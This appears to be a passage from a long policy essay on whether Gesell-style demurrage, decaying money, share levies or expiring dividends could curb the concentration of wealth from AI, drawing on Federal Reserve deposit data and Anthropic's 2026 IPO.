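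Financial institutions escaped mainly by lending for longer, as banks did, or by moving money abroad. Danish banks held more foreign assets, Swiss banks took on more foreign currency, and Japanese insurers and pension funds bought many more foreign securities.

### The limit that banknotes set

In *Marvin Goodfriend and the Zero Lower Bound*, former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke writes that negative interest rates are limited because anyone can hold cash, which pays zero, instead of accepting a loss.

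In practice, interest rates can fall somewhat below zero before savers move into cash, because keeping a lot of cash is expensive. A million dollars in hundred-dollar notes weighs about ten kilograms and needs a vault, guards and insurance. Estimates of the limit range from −0.25% to −0.75% for Canada and go below −1% for Denmark and Sweden. The limit depends on the value of the largest banknote, since the same sum takes less room in higher denominations.

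No country cut interest rates far enough below zero to show when savers would move to cash in large numbers. In Denmark, withdrawals at bank counters stayed slightly below their long-run trend while households were paying a charge on deposits. Even if every krone withdrawn in 2020 and 2021 had been an attempt to avoid the charge, this would have removed only about 2% of the affected deposits. In 2016 the German insurer Munich Re stored a trial sum in banknotes, but few companies did the same.

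A 5% charge, however, would take about 500,000 a year from the hypothetical founder, enough to pay for a very good vault to hold the money as banknotes. Any charge close to Gesell's therefore has to apply to banknotes as well as accounts.

### Ways to charge for cash

Gesell used stamps to make cash lose value. Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, updated the idea in *Overcoming the Zero Bound on Interest Rate Policy* (2000). He proposed a tax, which officials could vary daily, on the electronic balances that banks hold at the central bank. To stop people from moving into cash, he suggested putting a magnetic strip in each banknote to record the tax due. Two $20 notes that had left the bank at different times would then have different values, as units of digital money with different expiry dates do.

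The economist Willem Buiter accepts that such a tax would let an economy escape a slump in which interest rates are stuck at zero, but adds that the government would have to weigh the benefits against the cost of administering it.

In 2009 the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw discussed another scheme, without fully endorsing it. Once a year the central bank would draw a digit from zero to nine, and every note whose serial number ended in that digit would stop being legal tender. Someone with many notes would lose about a tenth of them, while someone with a single note would have a one-in-ten chance of losing it.

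Agarwal and Kimball (2019), in *Enabling Deep Negative Rates to Fight Recessions*, prefer an approach that Robert Eisler proposed in 1932 and Buiter revived. The notes stay the same, but their value at the bank changes. Commercial banks get notes from the central bank's cash window, where a $100 note costs $100 of electronic money. The central bank could lower this price slightly every day. If it wanted cash to lose 1% a year, a $100 note would be worth $99.92 after one month and $99 after twelve, whether a bank was depositing or withdrawing it.

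Suppose the charge on accounts is 5% a year and the price of notes falls at the same rate. A saver withdraws $10,000 and keeps it in a safe. When she deposits the notes a year later, the bank credits her with $9,500, the same amount she would have had if she had left the money in her account, and she has also paid for the safe. After ten years, a $100 note would be worth about $60.

The scheme works only if people set prices, wages and debts mainly in electronic money. Shops could then choose to add a surcharge for cash payments. Where the law does not allow an exchange rate between notes and deposits, Agarwal and Kimball suggest that the central bank charge commercial banks a rental fee on the notes they take out.

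They also consider abolishing cash, or only large notes, but think this would change people's lives too much. They cite India as a warning. In November 2016 its government cancelled the two largest banknotes, which made up about 86% of the cash in use by value, and gave people until the end of December to pay them into a bank, which in effect gave the whole country expiring money. The government hoped that people with illegal fortunes would not dare to bring in their notes, but more than 99% of the notes came back. People who lived on cash queued for hours, and small traders lost business.

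Agarwal and Kimball want a deep negative rate for a short time in a recession, and propose that the central bank subsidise banks that keep the rate on small accounts at zero. The subsidy would protect the hypothetical nurse, but not a cleaner without a bank account who keeps her wages in notes. A critic in an article published by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) objects that devaluing notes is a tax that leaves their holders worse off. The critic would prefer to aim for zero inflation and fight recessions by other means, if any work equally well.

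### Dollars and stablecoins

The charges in Europe and Japan were small and temporary. Where money has lost value quickly for years, people have moved into foreign money, one of the substitutes Keynes listed. In Argentina, consumer prices more than tripled in 2023, so a peso note kept all year lost about two-thirds of its buying power. Argentines have long kept their savings in dollar notes at home and priced their houses in dollars. From 2019 the government let most people buy no more than $200 a month at the official rate. A black market supplied the rest, at times for twice the official price. The government lifted most of these limits for individuals in 2025.

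During Zimbabwe's hyperinflation, shops and workers stopped accepting the national currency, and in 2009 the government gave up on it and let people use foreign money for everything. A decaying currency would be destroyed if people switched to other money in this way.

Stablecoins have made foreign money easier to hold. The issuer of a dollar stablecoin backs its tokens with bank deposits and short-term government bonds. A person with a phone can buy $20 worth without opening an American bank account or finding a dealer in banknotes. American law since 2025 bars issuers from paying interest to holders, so a stablecoin earns about as much as a banknote. Like a banknote, it has no holding charge, and it doesn't need a vault. If a central bank lowered the value of its own notes, savers could no longer protect their money by holding those notes, but they could still buy dollar stablecoins.

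These countries are a poor guide to how many people would leave a currency with 5% demurrage and steady prices, because their savers faced far larger losses. If prices in the United States rise by 3% a year, the dollar should lose about 3% a year against a currency with steady prices. A saver who moves into dollars would avoid the 5% demurrage but lose about 3%, for a gain of roughly two points a year. Exchange rates often move by 10% in a year, so a cautious saver may well stay. People would have a much stronger reason to leave if they came to doubt that the issuer would keep prices steady.

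### Which ways out are cheapest

Whether it pays to leave depends on three numbers. Let *k* be the cost of moving money into another asset and back, *s* the yearly cost of holding that asset and *d* the yearly charge on money. The move pays for itself after

*k* / (*d* − *s*) years,

and never does if *s* is larger than *d*. The table applies this to the Danish rate and to Gesell's. The costs are rough assumptions for an ordinary saver in a rich country, and the calculation leaves out any income from the asset or change in its price. The routes run from the cheapest to the dearest over the first year.

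| Route | In and out (*k*) | Per year (*s*) | Pays at 0.75% after | Pays at 5.1% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, through a fund | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Banknotes in a vault | 0 | 1% | Never | At once |
| Stablecoins | 1% | 0 | 16 months | 10 weeks |
| Foreign bank account | 2% | 0 | 32 months | 5 months |
| Stocks of household goods | 0 | 3% | Never | At once |
| Gold | 4% | 0.5% | 16 years | 10 months |
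| Land or a house | 8% | 0 | 11 years | 19 months |

The figures fit what the Danes did. At 0.75%, shares were the only quick way to come out ahead, and people who already owned shares bought more, while holdings of cash and houses hardly changed. At 5.1%, every route pays off within two years, so the Danish experience probably understates how much money would leave under Gesell's charge, even though aversion to negative rates may already have caused much of the Danish response.

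Not everyone can use every route. Anyone can keep a few hundred euros in a drawer or buy three months' washing powder early, but only up to a point. Stablecoins need only a phone, some confidence with technology and trust in the issuer. Shares are cheap to buy, but they can fall by a third in a year, so they are a bad place to keep next month's rent. Land needs a large sum or a mortgage. A wealthy person can use all of these at once and pay somebody to arrange it. A household that spends its wages every month can use almost none, although it has little money for the charge to reduce.

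Some of these routes would take much more force to close than others. For banknotes, the central bank would only have to keep lowering the price it pays for notes at its cash window. Closing off foreign accounts would require capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across a border. The government would have to enforce them against people like the Argentines who bought dollars on the street. Controls would also hinder ordinary trade, because importers need foreign money and can overstate how much they need.

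Stablecoins would be harder to block. A government can order exchanges and banks not to deal in them, as China has done with cryptocurrencies generally, but people can still send tokens directly to each other. Officials would have to watch payments closely, and they would probably catch small users more often than professionals.

A government could restrict gold ownership, as the United States did in 1933, when President Roosevelt ordered Americans to exchange most of their gold coins and bars for paper dollars. Private ownership did not become fully legal again until the end of 1974. Gesell proposed nationalising land, which would have stopped savers from buying it to avoid holding money. A yearly tax on land value would have a similar effect without a change of owner. A government could not sensibly stop people from storing soap and tinned food, but storage space limits how much a household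 can keep.

Shares are the cheapest escape route for savers, and the one governments are least willing to close, since many of them encourage people to invest. Capital controls would not stop savers from buying shares in domestic companies. Only a charge on the shares themselves would stop them from sheltering savings.

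## What the owners of AI hold, and who would pay

The owners of AI already keep nearly all their wealth in shares, while most other households keep a much larger share of theirs in the bank. American wealth statistics and the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic in November 2026 can be used to estimate what each group would pay.

### Who holds the money

The US Federal Reserve estimates every quarter what households at different levels of wealth own. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, staff divide national totals among five groups, using a detailed household survey held every three years. After the latest survey they forecast each group's share, so the newest figures are partly projections. The Federal Reserve's "deposits" category combines banknotes, current accounts, time deposits (savings left with a bank for a fixed period) and short-term investments.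 The table treats this category as money and applies a charge of 5.2% a year, the cost of Gesell's stamps.

| Households by wealth | Deposits | Share of all deposits | Deposits as share of own wealth | Charge as share of own wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $1.45 trillion | 10.2% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Top 1%, including the top 0.1% | $3.32 trillion | 23.4% | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| Next 9% | $5.01 trillion | 35.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% |
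| Next 40% | $5.09 trillion | 35.8% | About 10% | About 0.5% |
| Bottom half | $0.78 trillion | 5.5% | 18.2% | 0.9% |

The deposit totals are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from the Federal Reserve's *Total Deposits Held by the Top 1% (99th to 100th Wealth Percentiles)* and the matching series for the other groups. The last two columns compare each group's deposits with its wealth in the same quarter, which varies by group from late 2025 to mid-2026. The figure for the next 40% is an estimate. The Federal Reserve reports that these households had assets of $59.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, and subtracting the other groups' wealth from the national total leaves them with roughly $50 trillion after debts.

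The top 0.1% hold nearly twice as much in deposits as the bottom half. Their share of all deposits has more than doubled from 4.5% in 1989, when the Federal Reserve series begins.

But they own an even larger share of other assets. The Federal Reserve estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 the top 1% held 31.7% of household wealth and 23.5% of deposits, while the bottom half held 2.5% of wealth and 5.5% of deposits. A flat-rate charge on money would therefore cost the bottom half about three times as much as the top 0.1%, as a share of wealth.

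The top 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, or 53% of their wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. Those holdings had grown by $2 trillion in a year, and the group's total wealth had grown by $2.6 trillion. Gesell's charge on all of their deposits would have taken about $75 billion, or 3% of that total gain.

### How fast a fortune grows under the charge

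Suppose a share *m* of someone's wealth is money, which earns nothing and decays at a rate *d*, and the rest earns a return *r*. Before any spending or new saving, their wealth grows each year by

(1 − *m*) × *r* − *m* × *d*.

The first part is the return on the other assets, and the second is the demurrage charge. The table uses 10% for the return and Gesell's 5.2% for the charge.

| Who | Share of wealth in money | Growth without the charge | Growth with the charge |
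|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical AI founder | 0.1% | 9.99% | 9.98% |
| An owner with slightly more money | 1% | 9.90% | 9.85% |
| Average for the top 0.1% | 5.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| A household with half its wealth in money | 50% | 5.0% | 2.4% |

The owner with 1% of their wealth in money loses 0.052% of their wealth a year to the charge. Their fortune doubles in about seven years and four months without the charge, and two weeks later with it. The household with half its wealth in money loses 2.6% a year, and its doubling time rises from 14 years to 29. The assumed 10% return on other assets is probably too high for this household, because its main asset besides money may well be a car, which usually loses value.

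If the shares keep rising, the percentage of the owner's wealth held in money also falls below 1%. An owner who never adds to the bank account has only about 0.2% of their wealth in money after ten years, so the charge takes a smaller and smaller fraction of the fortune as it grows.

### The Anthropic co-founders

Before going public, Anthropic had to disclose how many shares its main owners held. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder held between 232 million and 244 million shares, about 1.4% of the company. The IPO price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. At the closing price, each co-founder's stake was worth about $23 billion, and the seven stakes together about $164 billion.

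Estimates of Anthropic's total value differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion at the close. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at the opening price. That price was only 15% above the close, so the two valuations must count different numbers of shares. Lichtenberg's estimate of 16.9 billion shares, which includes shares the company may have to issue later, gives about $1.6 trillion at the close.

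The co-founders did not have to disclose their bank balances. If each had $10.7 million, the average for a household in the top 0.1%, Gesell's charge would take about $560,000 a year from each co-founder, or 0.002% of the value of their stake. Each stake lost about $3.5 billion between the open and close of the first day of trading. To take that much in a year, the charge would have to apply to a bank balance of $67 billion.

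Founders do hold a lot of money briefly when they sell shares. Lichtenberg notes that all seven co-founders registered to sell some of theirs in the offering. Someone who sells $1 billion of shares and leaves the proceeds in the bank would pay about $142,000 a day in demurrage, and so would have a good reason to buy other assets within the week.

The charge would not reduce the co-founders' control of the company either, because that control depends on a special share, and another company they jointly own decides its vote. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which would shrink their fortunes far more than any charge on money. But giving shares away need not reduce their control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already put 4.6 million shares, worth about $446 million at the closing price, into charitable funds, and he still votes them.

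### Spending without holding money

An owner who wants to spend wealth held in shares must first turn some of it into money, and the simplest way is to sell. In the United States, the federal government then taxes the gain at up to 23.8%. At that rate, a founder whose shares cost almost nothing would have to sell about $26 million of them to have $20 million to spend.

Borrowing avoids both the sale and the income tax, because a loan is not income. The founder pledges shares to a bank, which agrees to lend up to a fraction of their value. When a bill arrives, the founder borrows the money and pays the bill, often on the same day. If the founder borrowed $20 million a year and each sum sat in the account for three days, Gesell's charge would be about $8,500 a year.

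The debt can grow for decades without causing trouble. If the founder borrows $20 million a year at 5% and adds the interest to the loan, the debt reaches about $1.3 billion after thirty years. If the founder's $10 billion of shares also grows at 5%, it is worth $43 billion by then, so the debt is 3% of the fortune. When the founder dies, American tax law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at that day's price. They can sell enough to repay the bank and owe no tax on the earlier gain, although estate tax may apply.

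Borrowing against shares carries some risk, because if they fall sharply, the bank can demand more collateral or sell the shares it holds as collateral. Banks lend less against a share that can drop 13% in a day, as Anthropic's did after it opened, and many companies limit how many shares their executives may pledge. These risks and limits matter little to someone who borrows a few percent of their fortune.

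Demurrage could make the loans cheaper. In Rehme's short-run model, Gesell's charge lowers interest rates by about 0.9 percentage points. If the hypothetical founder has $10 million in the bank and owes $100 million, the charge costs $520,000 a year and the lower rate saves $900,000, a net gain of $380,000. With the same bank balance, the founder would gain from any debt above about $58 million. The advantage would fade if interest rates recovered, as they do in Rehme's long-run results.

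A founder who could borrow at 0% could spend $20 million a year for thirty years, keep every share, and owe only $600 million at the end, whereas Gesell expected zero interest to make people use up their fortunes. Banks eager to lend their money before it lost value would probably look for the safest borrowers first, and someone who pledged listed shares worth twice the loan would be among them.

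Ordinary borrowers would gain too. The next 40% of households owe roughly $9 trillion, mostly on their homes. If they all eventually paid 0.9 percentage points less interest, they would save about $80 billion a year, or $1,500 per household. This is a better argument for decaying money than its effect on the founder's bank account. The savings depend on interest rates staying lower, and home buyers would lose some of the gain if cheaper mortgages pushed up prices.

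### The companies' own cash

AI companies hold much more money than their founders do. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had also raised $45.7 billion from private investors in May and June, Lichtenberg reports.

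Part of the money from the offering goes to shareholders who sold, but if the company kept all of it in the bank for a year, Gesell's charge would cost it $4.2 billion. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $11.5 billion, so the charge would be a little more than a month's sales.

Shareholders would ultimately bear that cost. A co-founder with 1.4% of the company would lose about $59 million, roughly a hundred times the charge on a personal account of $10.7 million. The charge would therefore reach AI owners mainly through their companies. Even so, $59 million is only about 0.25% of the co-founder's $23 billion stake, and the company could avoid most of the charge by holding short-term government bonds instead of cash, as many companies already do.

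If the company could not avoid the charge, it would have a reason to buy chips and data centres sooner. If it planned to spend $80 billion evenly over two years, its average balance would be $40 billion and the charge would come to about $4.2 billion. Spending the money evenly over one year instead would halve the charge, saving 2.6% of the budget, and the company would buy its equipment six months earlier on average.

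A saving of 2.6% would rarely decide when a company buys chips. If chips of a given power become 30% cheaper each year, waiting six months saves about 16%. AI companies buy early anyway because they fear falling behind their rivals, which affects them much more than a charge on idle cash. The $518 billion in the PYMNTS headline is more than six times what Anthropic raised in its offering, and a company with ambitions on that scale does not need demurrage to make it spend.

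If the charge did bring spending forward, it could either raise or lower wealth concentration. The money would go to chipmakers and builders, who would then have to pay the charge or pass the money on. At first the extra orders would mostly raise chip prices and chipmakers' profits. Later there would be more data centres, each earning a lower return. More computing power sooner could also lead machines to take over workers' tasks sooner.

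### The case for equal payments

The best argument for the charge is that most people would receive more than they paid if the government divided the proceeds equally, because rich households hold far more money than poor ones in absolute terms.

Household deposits total $14.2 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve, so a 5.2% charge would raise roughly $739 billion a year if nobody moved any money. The Federal Reserve counts 54 million households between the 50th and 90th percentiles, which implies about 135 million in all. Split equally, the revenue would give each household about $5,470.

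| Group | Average deposits | Charge | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $11,500 | $600 | $5,470 | +$4,870 |
| Next 40% | $94,300 | $4,900 | $5,470 | +$570 |
| Next 9% | $413,000 | $21,500 | $5,470 | −$16,000 |
| Top 1%, without the top 0.1% | $1.5 million | $80,200 | $5,470 | −$74,800 |
| Top 0.1% | $10.7 million | $558,000 | $5,470 | −$552,000 |

About $360 billion a year would move from the richest tenth of households to everyone else. The bottom half would gain almost $330 billion a year, nearly 8% of its total wealth. Critics who point only to the founder's tiny charge overlook this large redistribution.

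Even with a threshold of $250,000 per household, the charge would raise at least $258 billion from the richest tenth, or about $1,900 for every household in the country. The actual amount would be higher, because this estimate lets households below the threshold offset those above it. Hardly anyone in the bottom half would pay.

Advocates could also extend the charge to money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let savers withdraw at any time. The Federal Reserve counts these funds separately from deposits. Its data show that households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles had $986 billion in them in early 2026, about half as much as they had on deposit, while the bottom half owned only 1% of all such funds. Including them would make the charge fall more heavily on the rich and remove one easy way of avoiding it.

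### Why the sum would be smaller

The $739 billion estimate is too high for Gesell's version of the charge. It includes time deposits, which Gesell would have exempted because the saver has already lent that money to the bank. The estimate fits Anwar's public accounts better, but people would probably keep less in them than they now keep in banks.

People would also move their money to avoid the charge, and wealthy people would probably move more of it. Buying existing shares would not change the total collected, because the seller would then pay instead. But if a saver buys a bond from her own bank or repays a loan, the deposit disappears and nobody pays.

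Suppose the richest tenth of households got rid of 60% of their deposits by buying bank bonds or repaying loans, and everyone else got rid of 20%. The charge would raise $418 billion, and the equal payment would fall to about $3,090. The average household in the bottom half would still gain about $2,600 a year, but the average household in the next 40% would lose about $830 instead of gaining $570. These percentages are illustrative, but the middle groups could easily end up losing, because they have enough money to pay a noticeable charge and are less likely than the rich to have someone who manages their money for them.

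### The payments compared with AI wealth

If nobody moved money to avoid it, the charge would raise $739 billion a year. Two years of that would be enough to buy Anthropic at its first-close value of $1.3 trillion, but hardly any of the money would come from the company's owners. The top 0.1% would pay $75 billion of the annual total. If the seven co-founders each had the average deposits for that group, they would pay about $4 million a year between them, while holding stakes worth $164 billion.

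Households between the middle of the distribution and the top 1% would pay 71% of the total, before counting the equal payments. Many are doctors, shop owners or retired people who keep part of their savings in the bank because they cannot afford to lose it in a stock market crash. The payments would narrow the gap between these savers and the poorer half of the country, which many people would consider worthwhile in itself, but they would barely narrow the gap between either group and an AI founder.

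The proceeds also would not keep pace with wealth from AI. Household deposits grew by 2.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the shares held by the top 0.1% grew by 18% in the year to the first quarter. If AI keeps raising share prices, the equal payments would shrink relative to the fortunes they were meant to offset.

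## Applying decay to company shares and public dividends

To cover wealth from AI, a government could apply the demurrage charge to company shares as well as money. It could also tax AI companies or take stakes in them, and use the proceeds to pay the public a dividend that expires.

### A yearly charge on everything

Suppose an owner starts the year with wealth *W*, earns a return *r* and then loses a fraction *d* of everything. What remains is

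*W* × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *d*).

A wealth tax at rate *d*, charged at the end of the year, leaves exactly the same amount as decay at the same rate, so decay that covers every asset is a wealth tax. At 5.2% a year, the cost of Gesell's stamps, the hypothetical founder with $10 billion would pay about $520 million, a thousand times the charge on the founder's bank balance. A fortune that returns 10% a year would double in about sixteen and a half years instead of a little over seven. If it returned only 5%, it would slowly shrink.

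Shares cannot simply decay as banknotes do. If a company cancelled 5% of each owner's shares, everyone would still own the same fraction of the company, and each remaining share would be worth about 5% more. Decay reduces the owners' wealth only if somebody else receives what they lose.

Korinek and Lockwood consider a charge of this kind, a yearly tax on AI capital, for a distant future. They compare it to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. The best rate is 4% in their simplest version, but it rises to about 11% if capital grows by 20% a year and people are less willing to postpone consumption. Until that future arrives, they advise against taxing the ordinary return on capital except as a fallback, because the tax discourages investment.

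A wealth tax paid in cash also needs a value for every asset. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed just above $97 on their first day of trading and at $88.91 on their second. A 5.2% tax on one co-founder's stake would have been about $1.2 billion on the first day and $1.1 billion on the second. Averaging the price over several months would solve this problem for listed shares, but an unlisted company has no daily price, and its founder may have little cash to pay with. Governments have often responded with exemptions. France's former wealth tax, for example, exempted many owners who ran their own companies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted twelve members with a yearly wealth tax in 1990 and four in 2017.

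### Paying the charge in new shares

A company could instead pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. To give the fund a fraction *d* of the company, it must issue

new shares = existing shares × *d* / (1 − *d*).

A 5% levy requires 5.26 new shares for every 100 existing shares, and a 50% levy requires 100. If the levy recurs every year at rate *d*, the private owners together keep (1 − *d*)^*t* of the company after *t* years. Their combined stake falls to half after about 13.5 years at 5%, 34 years at 2% and 69 years at 1%.

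If the decay is collected in shares, nobody has to value the company, because a 5% stake is the same fraction whatever the company is worth. Nobody has to sell shares or find cash to pay, either. If investors have overpriced AI, the public fund bears part of the losses.

Companies would look for ways to pass value to their owners outside the shares, such as large salaries, loans that pay a part of the profits, or a separate firm that holds the best technology. The law would have to count all of these. Control is harder to reach with a levy on shares. According to Zinner, the Class F share that gives Anthropic's founders control has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. The ordinary Class A shares together have the other 49.9%, however many there are. A levy paid in Class A shares could therefore take most of the founders' wealth over the years without letting other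 shareholders outvote them.

The levy also lowers what investors will pay. With a yearly levy, the share price formula becomes

share price = next year's dividend / (*r* − *g* + *d* × (1 + *g*)).

If investors require 7% and dividends grow at 3%, a share costs 25 times its dividend without a levy and about 16.5 times with a 2% levy. The price would fall by a third as soon as investors believed the levy was permanent. Existing owners would bear that loss, while later buyers would still earn 7% because they would pay the lower price.

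Decay would raise the return that new projects need. An investor who wants 7% after a 2% levy needs a data centre that earns about 9.2%, so companies would build fewer of them. A company with a large monopoly profit would probably build anyway. A single levy would avoid this problem if investors believed it would never be repeated, but a government that has taken shares once could do so again. Korinek and Lockwood consider a one-time tax on existing capital impractical for this reason, although in theory it does less damage than a yearly tax on the return.

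### Letting owners name the price

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a different answer to the valuation problem in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. Owners would declare a price for each asset, pay a yearly tax of around 7% of that price, and have to sell to anyone who offered that price. An owner who declares too low a price may have to sell the asset for less than they think it is worth, and one who declares too high a price pays extra tax.

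Suppose a company thinks a patent is worth $100 million, and there is a 7% chance each year that somebody would pay that much. Declaring $101 million would bring in an extra $1 million if the patent sold, or $70,000 a year on average. At a 7% tax rate, it would also add $70,000 to the yearly tax, so the company gains nothing by overstating the price. The declaration is honest when the tax rate equals the yearly chance of a sale.

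Self-assessment would add little for listed shares, which the market prices every day. It would help with patents, unlisted companies, scarce sites and perhaps trained models. It could also put a price on control of a company. If Anthropic's founders declared that their Class F share was worth $100 billion, they would owe $7 billion a year to keep it. If they declared much less, a rival could buy the share and, with it, a majority of the general vote.

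That is also the danger of the scheme, because the most likely buyers of control over an AI company are other technology giants and foreign states. A government would have to screen them, and with fewer possible buyers the founders could safely declare a lower price. Owners could also understate the price of a model that only their engineers know how to run. Investment would suffer, since anyone who improves an asset pays more tax on it and may have to sell it. Posner and Weyl accept some loss of investment and suggest a tax rate below the chance of sale, which makes owners overstate prices somewhat but protects their incentive to invest.

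### An AI dividend with an expiry date

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund of AI shares that would begin by paying every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The dividend would be ordinary money, but a government could give such a dividend an expiry date.

The case for paying a public dividend in expiring money is that it would reach shops soon and nobody could hoard it. That could help in a slump caused by too little spending. National voucher programmes suggest the gain would be modest at best, since vouchers that people had months to use raised spending about as much as cash did.

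The main drawback of an expiring dividend is that recipients could not save it. Someone who invests $1,000 a year at 5% has about $66,000 after thirty years. People with wages could still do this by spending the expiring money on groceries and saving part of their pay, but people who live on the dividend alone could not. If AI took most jobs and the dividend grew to replace wages, the expiry date would keep people who own nothing from saving, while people with shares could keep adding to them.

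Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control over capital they give people. A cash income gives people control only through elections, in which they choose the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives more, because the state votes as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Under what they call universal basic capital, citizens own shares themselves, so they keep their votes and dividends even if the state turns against them. The proposal that gives the most control would let each citizen switch off a particular piece of equipment, much as workers can strike.

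People who receive cash can move up this scale on their own by buying bonds, shares or a family farm. An expiry date would stop those with no other income from doing so, so an expiring dividend ranks below ordinary cash. Trammell and Ho also give reasons for a state to hand out capital instead of cash, and two of them count against expiry. People may save too little of a cash income, and a deadline would make them save even less. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from the excessive political influence of a few very rich people.

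How much ownership matters depends on whether governments would keep paying people whose work was no longer needed. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that governments would stop, but point out that rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people. If such payments are politically secure, relying on an expiring income is less risky.

A government could keep most of the benefit of expiring money, with smaller drawbacks, by letting people put it into a public share fund before the deadline. People could then save without hoarding the money. This is closer to Gesell's idea, since he wanted people to lend or invest what they did not spend.

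Elon Musk has offered children the opposite of an expiring dividend, a gift they would have to keep for a time. In October 2026 he promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, worth about $146 each and $10.5 billion in all (Cellini, 2026, *A Share of the Rent*). President Trump said the shares would go through government-backed investment accounts for children. Under the rules of those accounts, families could not refuse the shares and generally could not sell them for five years, or until the end of the year the child turned 17 if that came sooner. The children would gain little control over SpaceX, because each would receive only one share and the gift would cut Musk's share of the votes, which is more than 82%, by about a tenth of a percentage point.

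### Computing time as a dividend

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that people might one day receive a share of an AI model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. An expiry date would suit such a share better than it suits money, because unused chip time is lost, just as Gesell's potatoes rot. If 300 million people saved their credits and used them all in the same month, the data centres could not serve them. Many commercial AI subscriptions already have usage limits that reset without carrying over any unused allowance.

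The effect on wealth would depend partly on whether people may sell their computing hours. If they may, a person with no use for the hours can sell them to a company and invest the proceeds, so the entitlement works like a cash dividend that rises and falls with the price of computing. That price tends to fall, so the dividend would shrink unless the number of hours grew. If people may not sell, those who use AI least would waste most of their share.

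The other rule concerns who supplies the hours. If the government buys them at the market price, AI companies gain a large customer and their owners probably become richer. If the law requires companies to give away 5% of their capacity, the owners pay. Suppose a company earns 100 billion in revenue, spends 70 billion and could have sold all of its capacity. Its profit would fall from 30 billion to 25 billion, or by a sixth. This resembles a tax on capital, and it would make new data centres less worthwhile for the same reason a levy in shares would.

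### Few proposals join AI and decaying money

There are very few serious proposals to limit AI fortunes with decaying money, and the literatures on AI wealth and demurrage hardly overlap. Circles has a type of account for AI agents, but its founders do not present it as a remedy for AI wealth. Korinek and Lockwood's yearly charge reduces holdings of capital but not of money.

Ellen Brown, an American attorney who campaigns for public banks, does not propose that money should decay or expire, though her plan for public payments might seem the closest to doing so. In *The Abundance Paradigm* (2026), which Transcend Media Service republished, she argues that AI could produce far more than people without wages can buy. She proposes that the US Treasury issue money without borrowing and pay everyone a "universal high income", an idea she takes from Musk. A sovereign wealth fund like one Altman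 has proposed would complement these payments. She and Musk both expect the abundance of goods to prevent inflation.

Later parts of her series move further from the idea. *The AI Revolution* (Brown, 2026) reports that some readers feared programmable digital money and a future in which a tiny elite owns the machines. The title of *AI Abundance, Part 3* (Brown, 2026) calls for government money "without strings attached", which would rule out an expiry date.

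Demurrage would have some use in Brown's plan. Paying 340 million people $1,000 a month would create about $4.1 trillion of new money a year. Unless taxes withdrew it, the total would grow without limit. If all of it decayed at 5.2% a year, the total would level off at about $78 trillion (4.1 / 0.052). That is more than five times what American households now have on deposit, so the plan would still need heavy taxes or an enormous rise in output to avoid inflation.

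### The instruments of 2026

Politicians and AI companies have mostly turned to shares instead. The table shows what the main proposals would cost a founder with $10 billion in one AI company, assuming they did not affect the share price. The first two rows are for comparison.

| Instrument | Cost to the founder | Who votes the public's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gesell's charge on a $10 million bank balance | About $520,000 a year | There are none |
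| Levy of 5.2% a year in new shares | $520 million in the first year | Whoever runs the fund |
| Sanders's bill | $5 billion, once | A public commission |
| 5% government stake | $500 million, once | Not settled |
| A fund like Anthropic's | $500 million, when the fund gives the shares away | Nobody, on general matters |
| Token tax | Depends on how much the company can pass on to customers | There are none |

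Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and a 5% yearly payout would come to $350 billion. The President would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, subject to Senate confirmation, and they would use the shares' votes to block decisions they thought harmful.

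Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that the tax would cover businesses with more than $200 million in receipts from AI models, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI business, which would stop them from moving its value into an untaxed part of the company. A company that failed to hand over the shares would still owe them, plus a $1 million penalty. That penalty is trivial for a firm worth a trillion dollars, so enforcement would depend on other powers.

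Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them. The government also buys from these companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from natural resources that the state already owned or controlled. Sanders had already argued that the public has a claim to AI because it rests on humanity's collective knowledge. His office also says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The Treasury would owe nothing, but the fund and its dividends would shrink.

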